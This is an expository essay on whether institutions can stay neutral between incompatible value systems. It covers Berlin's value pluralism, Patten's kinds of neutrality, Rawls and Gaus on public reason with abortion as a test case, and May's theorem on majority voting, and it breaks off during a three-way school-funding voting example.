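# Can institutions mediate between incompatible value systems without taking sides? Voting, markets, open debate and the "marketplace of ideas"

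## What it means for an institution to be neutral between value systems

In political philosophy, a neutral institution settles disputes between people of different religious and moral convictions without siding with any of them. Liberal states claim that their constitutions, courts, elections and markets are neutral in this sense. An established church is an old test of that claim. Suppose a state gives one church official status, as England and Denmark do in different ways. Suppose also that the church's clergy open each session of parliament with a prayer, taxes help maintain its buildings, and everyone else may worship as they please. Supporters of this arrangement believe that a nation owes God public worship. Opponents, many of them devout members of other churches, believe that a state should not rank faiths.

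Each group judges the law from a value system, meaning a connected set of convictions about what is good, right or sacred. The part of a value system that concerns what makes a life worth living is called a conception of the good. Neither group is likely to convert the other, so they need their institutions to mediate, which means regulating the conflict so that both can live under common rules whether or not they ever agree.

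### Why a church is harder to split than a house

Two people who want the same house have a conflict of interest. They agree about what a house is for, and the only question is who gets it. Neither has to change their mind about anything to settle the conflict. The seller can hold an auction. If the two have inherited the house together, one can buy the other out, or they can let it and share the rent.

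The quarrel over the church is a conflict of values, because the two groups disagree about what the state may do. Parliament can compromise on parts of it, such as how much to spend on roofs. But if it offers opponents a tax rebate equal to their share of that sum, they will still live in a state that ranks faiths. Supporters who are given a cash grant in place of official status lose what they wanted, which was the nation's acknowledgement of God. Giving official status to three churches instead of one may seem worse to both sides. Each group's claim is also about the law that everybody lives under, so giving the group a share for its own use does not satisfy it.

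The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose work influenced much of this literature, drew a similar distinction in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969). He argued that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and experts or machines can settle those. In his view, politics proper begins where people disagree about ends. The two buyers do not quite fit this distinction, since no expert can tell them who ought to have the house. But they have a common measure, the price, which is missing from the quarrel over the church.

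### Value pluralism, and what does not follow from it

Berlin explained the missing measure by value pluralism, the thesis that there are several basic values which conflict and do not reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* reconstructs the opposing view, monism, as three assumptions, all of which Berlin rejected: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers are compatible. Liberty can conflict with public order, or mercy with justice, even when everyone understands both values correctly. Berlin also held that values can be incommensurable, by which he seems to have meant that there is no common measure of their relative importance in the abstract and that no value always takes priority over another.

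Philosophers use "incommensurable" in a weaker and a stricter sense. In the weaker sense, two things are incommensurable when nobody can say how much better one is than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of oatmeal, which may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast, but not by any amount we can state. A legislator might likewise know that religious freedom outranks a shared public faith and still have no idea how much of one to give up for the other. In the stricter sense, neither thing is better and they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. With strictly incommensurable values, a small improvement may not do this, so the legislator cannot treat the case as a tie.

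None of this makes Berlin a relativist as he understood the word. He compared relativism to a difference in taste over coffee, where one person takes it black, another takes it white, and there is nothing more to discuss. He thought that people can understand one another's moral views across cultures, that all cultures share some sense of good and evil, and that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering.

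*Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)* (Baltzly 2014) distinguishes value pluralism, the view that no single way of life is best, from the fact that reasonable and well-informed people continue to disagree about the good life. Pluralism is only one explanation of that disagreement. An "exclusivist" holds that one conception of the good is true and the rest are mistaken, while a "nihilist" holds that there is no truth to find. In a dispute over an official church, the church's supporters are mostly exclusivists, and so are many of its opponents, who belong to a different church. Baltzly counts this against pluralism as a public philosophy, and with reason. A government that abolished the church's status on the ground that no way of life is best would contradict most of the people whose dispute it was trying to settle.

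Some theorists nevertheless think that pluralism, if true, supports liberal institutions. The best known is William Galston, a political theorist and former adviser in the Clinton White House. In a Washington panel discussion, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he argues that even a perfectly democratic vote could not legitimately establish a religion. He treats this as a fixed point of American constitutional law, along with the Supreme Court's 1925 decision that no state may outlaw parochial schools, and looks for principles that would explain such limits. Two of these are value pluralism and what he calls expressive liberty, the capacity of individuals and associations to live by their deepest sense of what gives life meaning. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he describes expressive liberty as the free exercise of religion,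 extended to convictions that are not religious.

The argument is roughly that many ways of life are legitimate and there is no scale for ranking them, so someone who forces others into his own way of life cannot claim that theirs was worse. There is therefore a strong but rebuttable presumption in favour of letting people and groups live as they see fit.

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that the last step follows. In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* (2009), he argues that it is a mistake to treat incommensurability as a reason for toleration, and that pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty. A minister in the imagined state who had read Berlin might say that a common public faith and freedom from official religion are both genuine goods, that no scale ranks them, and that the government has chosen the faith. Pluralism gives nobody grounds to call that choice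 an error. John Gray had already argued against Berlin that if liberty is one incommensurable good among others, a society that ranks it low is not necessarily inferior.

In a review of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism*, Green sets out and largely accepts Galston's reply to Gray. Galston argues that people can appeal to pluralism to defend choosing a narrow or unfree life for themselves, but not to force that life on others or to keep in members who have lost the faith, so every group must leave its members a real way out. This is a good argument against forced conversion, but a weaker one against the official church, where dissenters worship freely and anyone may leave. It also relies on a further premise, that nobody may conscript another person into his own way of life, which is not part of the claim that there are many values. Green finds a similar slip in Galston's argument that democracy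 cannot override all other values if no value does. Even if some values are incommensurable, as pluralists hold, the ones that matter most for judging governments may still be comparable, or one form of government may be better on some counts and worse on none.

Arneson is therefore right about the logic. Galston himself grants, in the chapter *From Value Pluralism to Liberal Pluralist Politics*, that accepting pluralism leaves its political implications open. An argument from plural values to neutral institutions needs a further value as a premise.

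### Intentions, policies and effects

Arguments about neutrality are difficult partly because the word has had so many meanings. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, finds it applied to the aims of legislators, the effects of policy, the proper functions of the state and a ban on enforcing moral character, among other things. In a different paper with the same main title, *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten sorts out the main meanings by dividing policy-making into three parts: the lawmakers' intentions (I), the policy they adopt (P) and its foreseeable effects (E). A critic can assess the state's neutrality by looking at any of the three.

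Neutrality of intention can concern either a policy's aim or its justification. A state violates neutrality of aim when it sets out to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgement that some conception of the good is worth more or less than others. Legislators who establish a church because they think its teaching is true violate neutrality of justification. But Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the teaching is true. They expect that a tie to the majority's religion will make the state more legitimate in the eyes of many citizens, and so more effective at its other tasks. Their policy is neutral in both senses, because they aim at an effective state and justify the policy by the value of having one. Yet the members of every other church still see the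 state favouring one religion. Neutrality of justification is therefore too weak a requirement by itself, since it can permit even an official church.

Neutrality can instead be judged by effects. A state achieves neutrality of effect if its policies leave no conception of the good more or less successful than its rivals, measured against some baseline, or if it offsets the difference with other policies. An official church presumably fails this test, because official status helps it, but so does nearly every other policy. Freedom of religion makes life harder for dull or unpopular creeds, which would keep more members if the law forbade people to leave. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people whose ideals are expensive. Liberals accept both consequences and see no duty to compensate anyone, so they cannot have been asking for equal effects. The meaning of "success" is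 also unsettled, since a creed can do well by gaining adherents or by becoming easier to practise. The verdict depends on the baseline too. Creating an official church helps that church compared with a country that never had one, but if the baseline is a country that has had one for centuries, abolishing its official status harms it, and its members will say that the state has turned against them.

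Patten therefore proposes to look at the policy itself. Neutrality of treatment requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally, however well they then fare. A philanthropist with two worthy projects could give each the amount it needs for both to succeed equally, or could give both the same amount. Neutrality of treatment resembles the second option. In another of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents want softball and a handful want cricket. The authority has treated the two groups equally even though the cricketers never find enough players for a proper game.

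The official church is not neutral by this standard, whatever the legislators' motives, because one faith gets the prayer and the roof money and the others get neither. Patten describes three ways to correct this. The state can withdraw from religion and keep only general rules that apply to everyone, which he calls privatization. It can provide only services that nearly everybody values, such as a fire brigade that protects a synagogue along with every other building. Or it can support each group in its own way, like a town that builds a skateboard park for some residents and squash courts for others.

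The weak point is how to measure "equal". Patten grants that his conception collapses into neutrality of effect unless the state's contribution can be measured without looking at the results. His examples of tax rates and playing fields are easy because everyone involved wants the same sort of thing. Money for roof repairs is harder to divide equally. A fixed sum for each congregation favours faiths with many small congregations, a fixed sum for each member favours faiths with large ones, and a faith that meets in private homes has no building of its own to repair. The clergy of all faiths could take turns leading the prayer in parliament, but citizens who want the state to say nothing about God would never get a turn.

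Patten's account of neutrality rests on a further value, which he does not claim is neutral. He calls it fair opportunity for self-determination, the chance to pursue the conception of the good that one actually has on fair terms with others. Neutrality can have partisan reasons, as when the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. But the underlying value limits the neutrality it justifies. Other weighty values can override the state's reason to be neutral, and some conceptions of the good fall outside its protection altogether. A church that wanted the law to forbid all other worship could not demand neutral treatment, because it would be claiming an opportunity that it meant to deny to everyone else. Whether any such starting value can be independent of the competing value systems is a central dispute over public reason, the requirement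 that laws rest on reasons which citizens of different value systems can accept.

Voting theorists have a narrower notion, formal neutrality, which concerns only the mechanics of a rule. A voting rule is formally neutral if it treats all options alike, whatever their names: if every voter swapped "establish the church" and "do not establish it" on the ballot, the result would swap too. Simple majority rule meets this condition. If 60 voters in 100 want the church established, they win, and 60 voters on the other side would also have won. A rule that requires two thirds for any change favours the status quo, because the same 60 voters lose if they want to create an official church but win if they want to keep an existing one. Formal neutrality is also one of the conditions from which the mathematician Kenneth May derived majority rule in 1952. Because the definition ignores what the options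 contain, a formally neutral vote can produce an official church. Galston's complaint is that the state may have no right to such a result even if the procedure is faultless.

### Neutral between whom, and for what purpose

All these definitions face the objection that real neutrality is impossible. The essayist Sarah Constantin agrees that it is, but thinks the objection misses the point. She considers a process neutral towards certain things when it treats them the same, and argues that people use such processes because they need to cooperate with others who disagree with them. The range of things a process must treat the same depends on whose cooperation they need and for what.

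Her historical example is the Dutch Republic of the late sixteenth century, where Catholics, Calvinists and several smaller sects had to stay united against Spain. No church could subdue the others, so the provinces wrote religious freedom into law. But the Reformed Church kept a privileged public position, and Catholics for a long time had to worship out of sight. The Republic did not treat its faiths equally by Patten's standard, but it met Constantin's if the arrangement was even-handed enough to keep the allies in the war.

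She compares a neutral procedure to a box where two people can safely put a quarrel while they get on with something else. Neither will use it if they suspect the other has rigged it, so it matters a great deal that the procedure looks fair, although in the long run an institution earns trust by being trustworthy. She also describes an ordinary university course on algorithms. It is neutral on religion and party politics because neither comes up, but it takes a position on the worth of grades and on which parts of computer science students should learn. An activist who thinks politics should interrupt everything could fairly object to the whole course. Even so, the course works for a wide range of students. Every such arrangement rests on some framework about which it cannot be neutral, so the useful question is whether its kind and degree of neutrality serve its purpose.

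This is a more workable idea than neutrality towards everything, and it explains why an institution can be neutral in one dispute and partisan in the next. But if groups are owed neutrality only in return for their cooperation, a group whose cooperation nobody needs has no claim to it. In the imagined state, a sect of two hundred people would be too small to affect the outcome of a war. Any claim the sect does have must rest on fairness, as Patten's argument does, and fairness is also a value that somebody has to defend.

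Four narrower questions are more useful than asking whether a vote, a market or an open debate is neutral in general. A referendum on the official church can illustrate the four questions.

- What goes in? A ballot paper records which option a voter prefers. It does not record whether she would find the other result mildly irritating or a betrayal of God.
- What comes out? A referendum yields one law for everybody, where a market or a system of private rights leaves many people with different results.
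- Where does a value judgement enter? Somebody decided who may vote, which options to print, what majority to require, and that the standing of a church was a fit subject for a vote in the first place.
- When does it stop working? A referendum does so when the losers would sooner break with the state than live under the winners' law, and it may do so earlier, if they come to believe that somebody rigged the count.

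## Public reason: limiting the reasons that may justify a law

Public reason limits which reasons can justify a law, whereas a referendum counts votes regardless of why people cast them. Citizens set aside any reasons for or against a law that depend on one contested value system, and the law is legitimate only if the remaining reasons are enough to support it. For example, a supporter of an official church who believes that a nation owes God public worship would have to set that belief aside and look for a reason that members of other churches, and people of no faith, could also accept.

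### Rawls and the search for shared reasons

The most influential version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he starts by observing that people living under free institutions normally hold conflicting religious and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable. Since argument will not remove the conflict, citizens have to decide what kinds of reasons they may offer one another for laws that bind them all.

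Rawls calls citizens reasonable if they meet two conditions. They offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, even when this goes against their own interests, as long as others do the same. They also accept what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary causes that lead careful people to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists several, including complicated evidence, vague concepts and the way a person's life experience affects how she weighs values. A reasonable citizen may be certain that her religion is true, but she cannot attribute all disagreement with it to stupidity or bad faith.

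Anyone who proposes a law must also think it reasonable for others to accept its terms as free and equal citizens, and not because someone has dominated or manipulated them. Rawls calls this the criterion of reciprocity. A reason that others can merely understand does not meet it. Servetus, the theologian burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but he could not, as an equal, accept Calvin's reasons.

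The restriction covers only constitutional essentials, such as the right to vote and the basic liberties, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On lesser questions, legislators may vote based on their whole value system. The duty applies to judges, legislators, ministers and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens should think as if they were legislators. Discussion in churches, universities and the media is exempt. Nobody may enforce the duty by law, since that would violate freedom of speech. People may also make religious arguments in political debate at any time, provided that they offer sufficient public reasons in due course. For example, a politician can open a speech on poverty with the Good Samaritan if she then defends her proposal with political values such as fair opportunity.

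Rawls excludes secular doctrines on the same terms as religious ones. He rules out appeals to John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality, a life spent examining and choosing one's own ends, because many religious citizens reject it. An equal share in political power can help justify a law, because he thinks reasonable citizens of any faith can endorse it.

Rawls illustrates public reason with the debate of 1784–85 over establishing the Anglican Church in Virginia. Patrick Henry argued that Christian teaching improves morals and preserves the peace. James Madison replied that an orderly society did not need an established church, and he knew that Pennsylvania had prospered without one. Rawls observes that both men relied almost entirely on political values. Public reason would therefore exclude the conviction that a nation owes God worship but admit Henry's case for the same institution. Legislators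 would be left to argue over whether an established church keeps the peace, and they could still vote to establish one.

### Gaus: one law, many reasons

Gerald Gaus, another American philosopher, saw no need for the reasons to be shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states a general principle that covers both views:

A law that coerces the members of a public is justified if and only if each member has a sufficient reason of their own to endorse it.

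A reason is sufficient when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. Theorists who follow Rawls hold the consensus view, which requires everyone to have the same reason for accepting a law, or at least a reason of a kind that everyone could share. On Gaus's convergence view, one person's reason may come from the Quran, another's from Mill and a third's from a trade union's rulebook, as long as each is a good reason for the person who holds it. Similarly, someone with apples who wants bananas can trade with someone who has bananas and wants apples, and neither has to understand the other's taste in fruit.

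Gaus asks what each person would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from her own starting points, rather than taking her current reasons exactly as they are. Someone who starts from scripture may well still have reasons based on scripture after reasoning this way. Others only need to see that she has a reason by her own standards.

*Defending Neutrality*, a Liberal Currents essay that draws on Gaus, gives the example of a law against pork, which would be neutral between Jews and Muslims because both religions forbid eating it. In a country containing only these two groups, the law might pass Gaus's test because each group would have its own religious reasons to accept it. It would fail a test of shared reasons unless somebody found another argument, perhaps from public health. But Gaus's test is harder to pass than the example suggests, because a religious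 reason not to eat pork is not in itself a reason to want the police to stop one's neighbours eating it. The law would also fail if even one citizen lacked sufficient reason to endorse it.

So the convergence view admits more reasons than the consensus view, both for and against a law. It would let supporters of an official church rely openly on what they think the nation owes to God. But the law would not be justified if a single devout member of another church lacked sufficient reason of her own to endorse it, even if Henry's argument about public peace had satisfied a Rawlsian.

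Kevin Vallier, who sides with Gaus, argues in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* that the demand for shared reasons discriminates against many communities of faith. Believers have to find substitutes for the reasons that move them, while citizens who already think about politics in terms of rights and opportunities can give their real reasons. Critics answer that convergence itself depends on a disputed philosophical claim, that what justifies a law to one person may not justify it to another. They also doubt that such a diverse public would agree on any rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaus replies that any of many different rules would be better for everyone than none. He thinks that philosophy cannot pick one of them and that societies settle on particular rules as their practices evolve.

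### Abortion and the status of the fetus

Abortion is a hard case for public reason because the two sides disagree about whom the law has to protect. Laborde (2018), in *Abortion, Marriage and Cognate Problems*, sets out the usual neutralist defence of a right to choose. Reasonable people disagree about whether a fetus is a person. A law that leaves the decision to each woman does not settle that question, and a woman who believes that the fetus is a person remains free to continue every pregnancy. A ban has to rest on a contested doctrine about the fetus. On this argument, public reason therefore permits a right to choose but not a ban.

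The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer does not object to legal abortion, but he argues in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017) that this defence of it fails. Laborde reports his answers to three forms of the defence.

In one form of the argument, opposition to abortion counts as a religious position, which public reason excludes. Kramer points to philosophers such as John Finnis, who argue against abortion from the biological continuity of the human organism, without mentioning God. A Rawlsian could respond that public reason excludes secular moral doctrines too. But the view that a fetus is not a person is also a contested moral doctrine. If legislators must set aside both views of the fetus, they no longer know whose rights they are supposed to protect.

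Other liberals argue from toleration that opponents of abortion should not impose their views on people who have good reason to reject them. Kramer replies that someone who may reasonably believe that abortion kills an innocent person has a good reason not to tolerate it. Still others try to balance the right to life against women's equality, and the philosopher Jonathan Quong says that only "unreasonable fanatics" would give either value no weight. Kramer objects that this assumes the answer, because nobody balances an adult's right not to be murdered against other people's interests, and someone who reasonably counts the fetus as a person has no reason to do so here.

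He is right that permitting abortion does not leave the question open. Suppose a legislature, troubled by philosophical disputes about personhood, let parents decide whether a newborn had a right to life. No one would call that law neutral about the status of newborns, because it would withdraw the protection every other person has. A right to abortion withholds that protection from the fetus, so a legislator who supports it on the ground that she takes no view about the fetus is in practice acting on a view about its status.

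The right to abortion could make sense even if the fetus is a person. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he keeps using their kidneys. He is a person with a right to life, but in her view that right does not entitle him to use someone else's body. If the same holds in pregnancy, a legislator can grant for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person and still defend abortion. Kramer's reply therefore succeeds against the view that the law takes no position, since the law has to deny the fetus some claim, but it needs a qualification, because that may be only the claim to use another person's body.

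Even this result is not neutral. Laborde notes that Thomson's argument may depend on assumptions about what a mother owes her child, which critics of abortion could reasonably reject. Someone who thinks that parents have duties they never agreed to will not accept Thomson's comparison of the fetus to a stranger who needs the use of another person's kidneys. A ban is no more neutral, since its supporters must assume either that the fetus has the moral claims of a person or some other contested view about the value of its life.

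In a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993), as *Justice and the Fetus* recounts, Rawls applied three political values to abortion: respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He held that the third overrides the other two. Many people read the footnote as an argument for a right to abortion in the first trimester, but Rawls later wrote that it expressed his opinion, which was not an argument. He also cited Cardinal Joseph Bernardin's case against abortion, which relied on public peace, human rights and accepted standards of moral behaviour. Rawls judged it to be clearly in the form of public reason, whether or not it was a good case.

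Where public reasons support both sides, Rawls wants citizens to vote for the balance of political values they sincerely think most reasonable. The result is legitimate, though not necessarily correct. Catholics who lose a vote on abortion may keep arguing against it and need not have abortions themselves, but they may not resist by force. This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but it is a considerable retreat from the claim that only one side has public reasons, and it lets a majority decide who counts as a person.

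Public reason is inconclusive here because it supports more than one answer. Philosophers distinguish this from cases where it is indeterminate and supports none. In indeterminate cases, defenders of public reason suggest postponing the decision, looking for an accommodation, or drawing lots. None of these helps much with abortion. If a legislature postpones the decision, the existing law still governs pregnancies. Few people on either side would let a lottery decide whether the state protects a person from being killed.

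Later writers have tried to settle the abortion question within Rawls's theory. Jeremy Williams argued in 2015 that fetuses fall outside the class of persons to whom Rawls's principles apply, so public reason would permit abortion in almost all circumstances. Arrell takes this argument to support Rawls's original claim that opposing a right to first-trimester abortion is unreasonable, though such a permissive result might seem to discredit the theory. This makes the theory more decisive but also confirms Kramer's diagnosis, because the conclusion now depends on who counts as a person.

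Kramer's own solution is to show that the opposing view is false, so that no reasonable person could still hold it. Laborde doubts that philosophy can do this, because the argument would have to make the non-personhood of fetuses as certain as the personhood of slaves.

She finds the same structure in the dispute over same-sex marriage. Liberals usually argue that equality requires the state to recognise same-sex unions. A conservative Catholic can agree that all citizens are equal and still say that marriage is by nature the unit in which a society reproduces itself. To apply equality here, liberals must first decide that marriage exists to affirm long-term loving relationships, which is a disputed claim about what marriage is.

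### Who decides what is reasonable

These cases suggest that contested values get through the filter unnoticed. Several critics argue more broadly that the filter itself is a product of one value system.

Thomas Nagel raised this objection early, against Rawls's starting device. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their class, talents, religion or conception of the good. He called this imagined choice the original position. Since the choosers do not know their aims, they want as much as possible of what is useful for almost any aim, such as liberty, opportunity and income. In a 1973 review, which Patten quotes, Nagel objected that this setup assumes a liberal and individualistic view, on which the best that anyone can wish for is to follow his own path without interference while respecting the rights of others. Liberty and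 income are much more useful to a person who wants to choose how to live than to a supporter of the official church, who wants to belong to a nation that worships together and cannot secure that with her own share.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who defended state support for valuable ways of life, attacked the requirement that laws be acceptable to citizens. If this means citizens as they are, racists can block a law against discrimination. If it means citizens as they would be after correcting all their mistakes, asking what they would accept adds nothing to asking directly which laws are right. Raz suspected that there is no stable position in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several replies, including that moderate idealisation may avoid both problems. Gaus attempts this with his "respectable amount" of reasoning, but it is hard to say how much is respectable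 without already having some idea of where the reasoning should lead.

Raz also asked why a believer should give priority to principles that Rawls presents as reasonable but not as true. If sinners do go to hell, a legislature that may not consider this will ignore the most important fact about the conduct it permits. Rawls's defenders point out that courts exclude some evidence, such as hearsay or the testimony of a spouse, without being indifferent to the truth. Hearsay is a poor comparison, since courts exclude it largely because it is unreliable. The rule about spouses is closer, because it gives up some of the truth to protect something else of value. Rawls wants to protect the relationship between free and equal citizens, which he calls civic friendship. Someone who believes that souls are at stake may well think that civic friendship does not justify excluding that belief from lawmaking.

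Alasdair MacIntyre went further in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He argued that standards of rational argument belong to particular traditions, and that liberalism, which began as a search for standards independent of all traditions, has become another tradition. On this view, a Thomist and a Rawlsian disagree about what a good reason is before they consider any particular law. *Natural Law and Public Reason* makes the related argument that Rawls's own theory is so complex and controversial that it is hardly more accessible than some of the arguments it is meant to exclude. MacIntyre's thesis does not rule out all agreement, though. Henry and Madison disagreed about establishment but could still discuss whether Pennsylvania was peaceful.

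The literary theorist Stanley Fish focused on the people liberals exclude. In *Mission Impossible* (1997), he argued that nobody can draw a boundary between church and state neutrally, because whoever draws it has already decided which convictions lie beyond it. Rawls's definition of a reasonable doctrine illustrates the point, since a doctrine must accept constitutional democracy to count as reasonable, and many fundamentalist doctrines do not. A religion may teach that salvation matters more than any political value, but if its followers let salvation override the political values of a constitutional democracy, Rawls classes their doctrine as unreasonable.

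This makes agreement among reasonable citizens less impressive than it sounds. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a principle that moral rules are valid only if a man called Albert endorses them. If Albert endorses the principle, it passes its own test, but that gives nobody else a reason to care. Similarly, Rawls selected reasonable citizens for their approval of public reason, so their approval is not enough to justify it.

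Defenders reply that "unreasonable" is a technical term and that unreasonable citizens need not lose any rights. They also point out that public reason excludes utilitarianism as well as theology. These replies are fair and answer the crudest version of the charge, that public reason is simply disguised secularism, but they don't address Fish's complaint that somebody has decided whose rejection of a law counts.

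Liberal Currents defends neutrality but concedes that the category of the reasonable always seems to contain a narrow band of liberals. It recommends Gaus's alternative of asking whether people are to blame for their views. The Amish drive dangerous, poorly lit buggies on busy roads, but blaming them makes no sense given what they believe, whereas Nazis know better, or should. This test admits more people than Rawls's does, but it leaves open who decides what a person should have known.

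### Neutrality with openly partisan foundations

The best answer to these critics gives up the claim that neutrality must itself have a neutral justification. Patten distinguishes two places that neutrality can occupy among our values. "Upstream" neutrality is a master principle that constrains every other justification, including the foundations. Some readers interpret the original position in this way, and Nagel's objection is then serious, because a single individualistic assumption at the start is enough to undermine the whole theory. "Downstream" neutrality is a policy that people adopt for reasons that need not be neutral. For example, the framers of a constitution might adopt a right that protects all opinions equally because they accept Mill's non-neutral argument that free speech reveals the truth and increases happiness.

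Patten never denied that his starting value, fair opportunity for self-determination, is individualistic, so a critic who shows that it is, as Nagel did with Rawls's, has not refuted his theory. Much of the charge against public reason loses its force for the same reason. Rawls wrote in 1997 that political values are intrinsically moral and that people who reject constitutional democracy will naturally reject public reason. By then his view was closer to the downstream kind than his critics tended to admit.

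This is still a large concession, because a downstream liberal cannot tell the supporters of an official church that the state takes no side between them and their opponents. She has to tell them that fair opportunity for self-determination matters more than the nation's public worship of God. They are entitled to ask why, and she has to defend her answer as one moral claim against another. MacIntyre and Fish are right to that extent, but they have not shown that all arrangements with partisan foundations treat people in an equally partisan way. Dissenters are better off when the state treats all churches alike than when it ranks them, whatever philosophy the state's founders held.

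For Patten, neutrality is also one strong consideration among others, so someone has to weigh it against them. Richard Arneson imagines a state that uses a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that even this could be slightly unfair. If the subsidy draws audiences away from musicals, musicals may become more expensive and worse, and their devoted fans lose out and gain nothing. But he accepts that a modest subsidy, even one funded by taxpayers, would be defensible if it saved opera from disappearing.

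The downstream approach does not help resolve the dispute over abortion, because Patten's value is owed to persons, and anyone who applies it must already know whether the fetus is a person.

### The dispute since the "autopsy"

In *Liberal neutrality on the good*, subtitled "An autopsy", Arneson (2003) examined the claim that justice requires governments to be neutral, extending religious toleration to all controversies about the good life. He thought the question was settled. By 2012, Patten found that rejecting neutrality was becoming the consensus even among liberal philosophers, and that Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, two of neutrality's leading defenders, had played the idea down. Patten defends a version modest enough that some of Arneson's allies could accept much of it. He holds that the state always has some reason of fairness not to promote a valuable way of life, but may sometimes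 do so anyway.

Public reason has fared better than neutrality, and its defenders now mostly argue with each other. Vallier and Ryan Muldoon described two projects in 2021. Followers of Quong try to make the central concepts of liberal politics fit together, while followers of Gaus study how people who reason very differently can resolve their conflicts. Most theorists still require shared reasons. Some are franker about their foundations than Rawls was in 1993. In 2022, Blain Neufeld based public reason on a political ideal of autonomy, and Laborde has urged liberals to be more honest and more modest in defending their proposals.

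Public reason has two unsolved practical problems. First, Rawls designed it for a society whose citizens accept it and know that others do, and theorists disagree about what it requires of people elsewhere. Second, a candidate who wants an official church for the glory of God can talk about public peace, as Patrick Henry did, and her opponents cannot be sure whether she means it. If they suspect that she does not, they have less reason to limit themselves to public reasons.

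Gaus and Muldoon point out the other difficulty, which is that people can agree on a moral rule but disagree about what it applies to. Everyone may accept that gratuitous harm is wrong, while some deny that hate speech is a harm or that a particular animal can suffer. Laborde's argument about marriage has the same form. In such cases citizens share a public reason but still cannot agree on what the law should be.

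## Voting: one decision from incompatible rankings

Citizens who share a public reason but still disagree about the law usually settle the disagreement by counting votes. Voters can act on any reason, without restating their convictions in terms that opponents could accept. One legislator may support church schools because he believes God commands it, and another because their pupils do well in exams, and their votes count equally. But the losers may get a law for which nobody has offered them a reason.

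### What a ballot leaves out

An ordinary ballot records at most a ranking of the options, and many ballots record only the first choice. It does not record why a voter prefers one policy to another or how much she cares.

The strength of people's preferences can matter a great deal. Suppose 60 citizens in 100 would mildly prefer to stop funding a small church's schools, and the other 40 believe that their children's salvation depends on those schools. Majority rule ends the funding. If we could measure the stakes, and they came to 1 for each member of the majority and 3 for each member of the minority, ending the funding would bring a gain of 60 and a loss of 120. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's general result, published in 2010, that majority voting produces the greatest total benefit if everyone has the same stake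 in the decision. If stakes differ, each vote would need to be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it meaningless to add up the strength of different people's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains his view that even if we could measure how strongly two people want opposite things, we would have no basis for saying how strong one desire must be to make up for the other. His doubt is especially hard to dismiss when values conflict, since there is no obvious way to weigh one citizen's fear for a soul against another's objection to paying for a creed he thinks false. Giving extra votes to people with strong feelings would also reward exaggeration. Equal votes avoid these problems, but they count a slight annoyance the same as a crisis of conscience, which is itself a judgement about what matters.

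### May's theorem and its narrow kind of neutrality

Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 is the best-known formal argument for majority rule. It concerns a choice between two options and sets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
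- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result does not turn against that option, and a tie becomes a win for it.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. In symbols, each vote *v* is +1 for one option or −1 for the other, and the rule *f* turns the list of votes into a result. Neutrality requires that *f*(−*v*₁, …, −*v*ₙ) = −*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ). Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the sum.

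To see the reasoning, suppose 100 voters divide 50 to 50. If they all switched sides, neutrality would require the opposite result. But the count would still be 50 to 50, and under anonymity only the count matters, so the result would also have to stay the same. The result must therefore be a tie, since no other result is its own opposite. If one voter then changes sides, making it 51 to 49, positive responsiveness requires the larger side to win, and more voters joining that side cannot undo the win.

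Every other rule breaks at least one condition. Giving bishops extra votes would violate anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the law violates neutrality because it favours the existing law. That can be a good idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, but someone then has to defend favouring the existing law.

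May's neutrality is the formal kind, which doesn't depend on what the options contain. If people vote on whether to close all of a minority church's schools, a simple majority is enough for either outcome. Yet closing the schools purely because voters think the church's teaching is worthless would violate Patten's neutrality of justification. Closing them while other churches keep theirs would also violate his neutrality of treatment. May's theorem applies only after somebody has reduced the dispute to two options.

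### Three school policies and no winner

Suppose that a legislature of 99 members must decide which schools receive public money. It can fund only secular schools (S), only church schools (C), meaning those of the official church, or all schools alike (F). The members form three groups of 33:

- The secularists rank the policies S > F > C. They want religion kept out of publicly funded schools, but if it has to come in, they would rather that no church had a monopoly.
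- The school-choice party ranks them F > C > S. It wants parents to choose, and it prefers some religious schooling to none.
- The church party ranks them C > S > F. It wants schools to teach the true faith. Failing that, it would rather have the state teach no religion than pay for the teaching of false ones.

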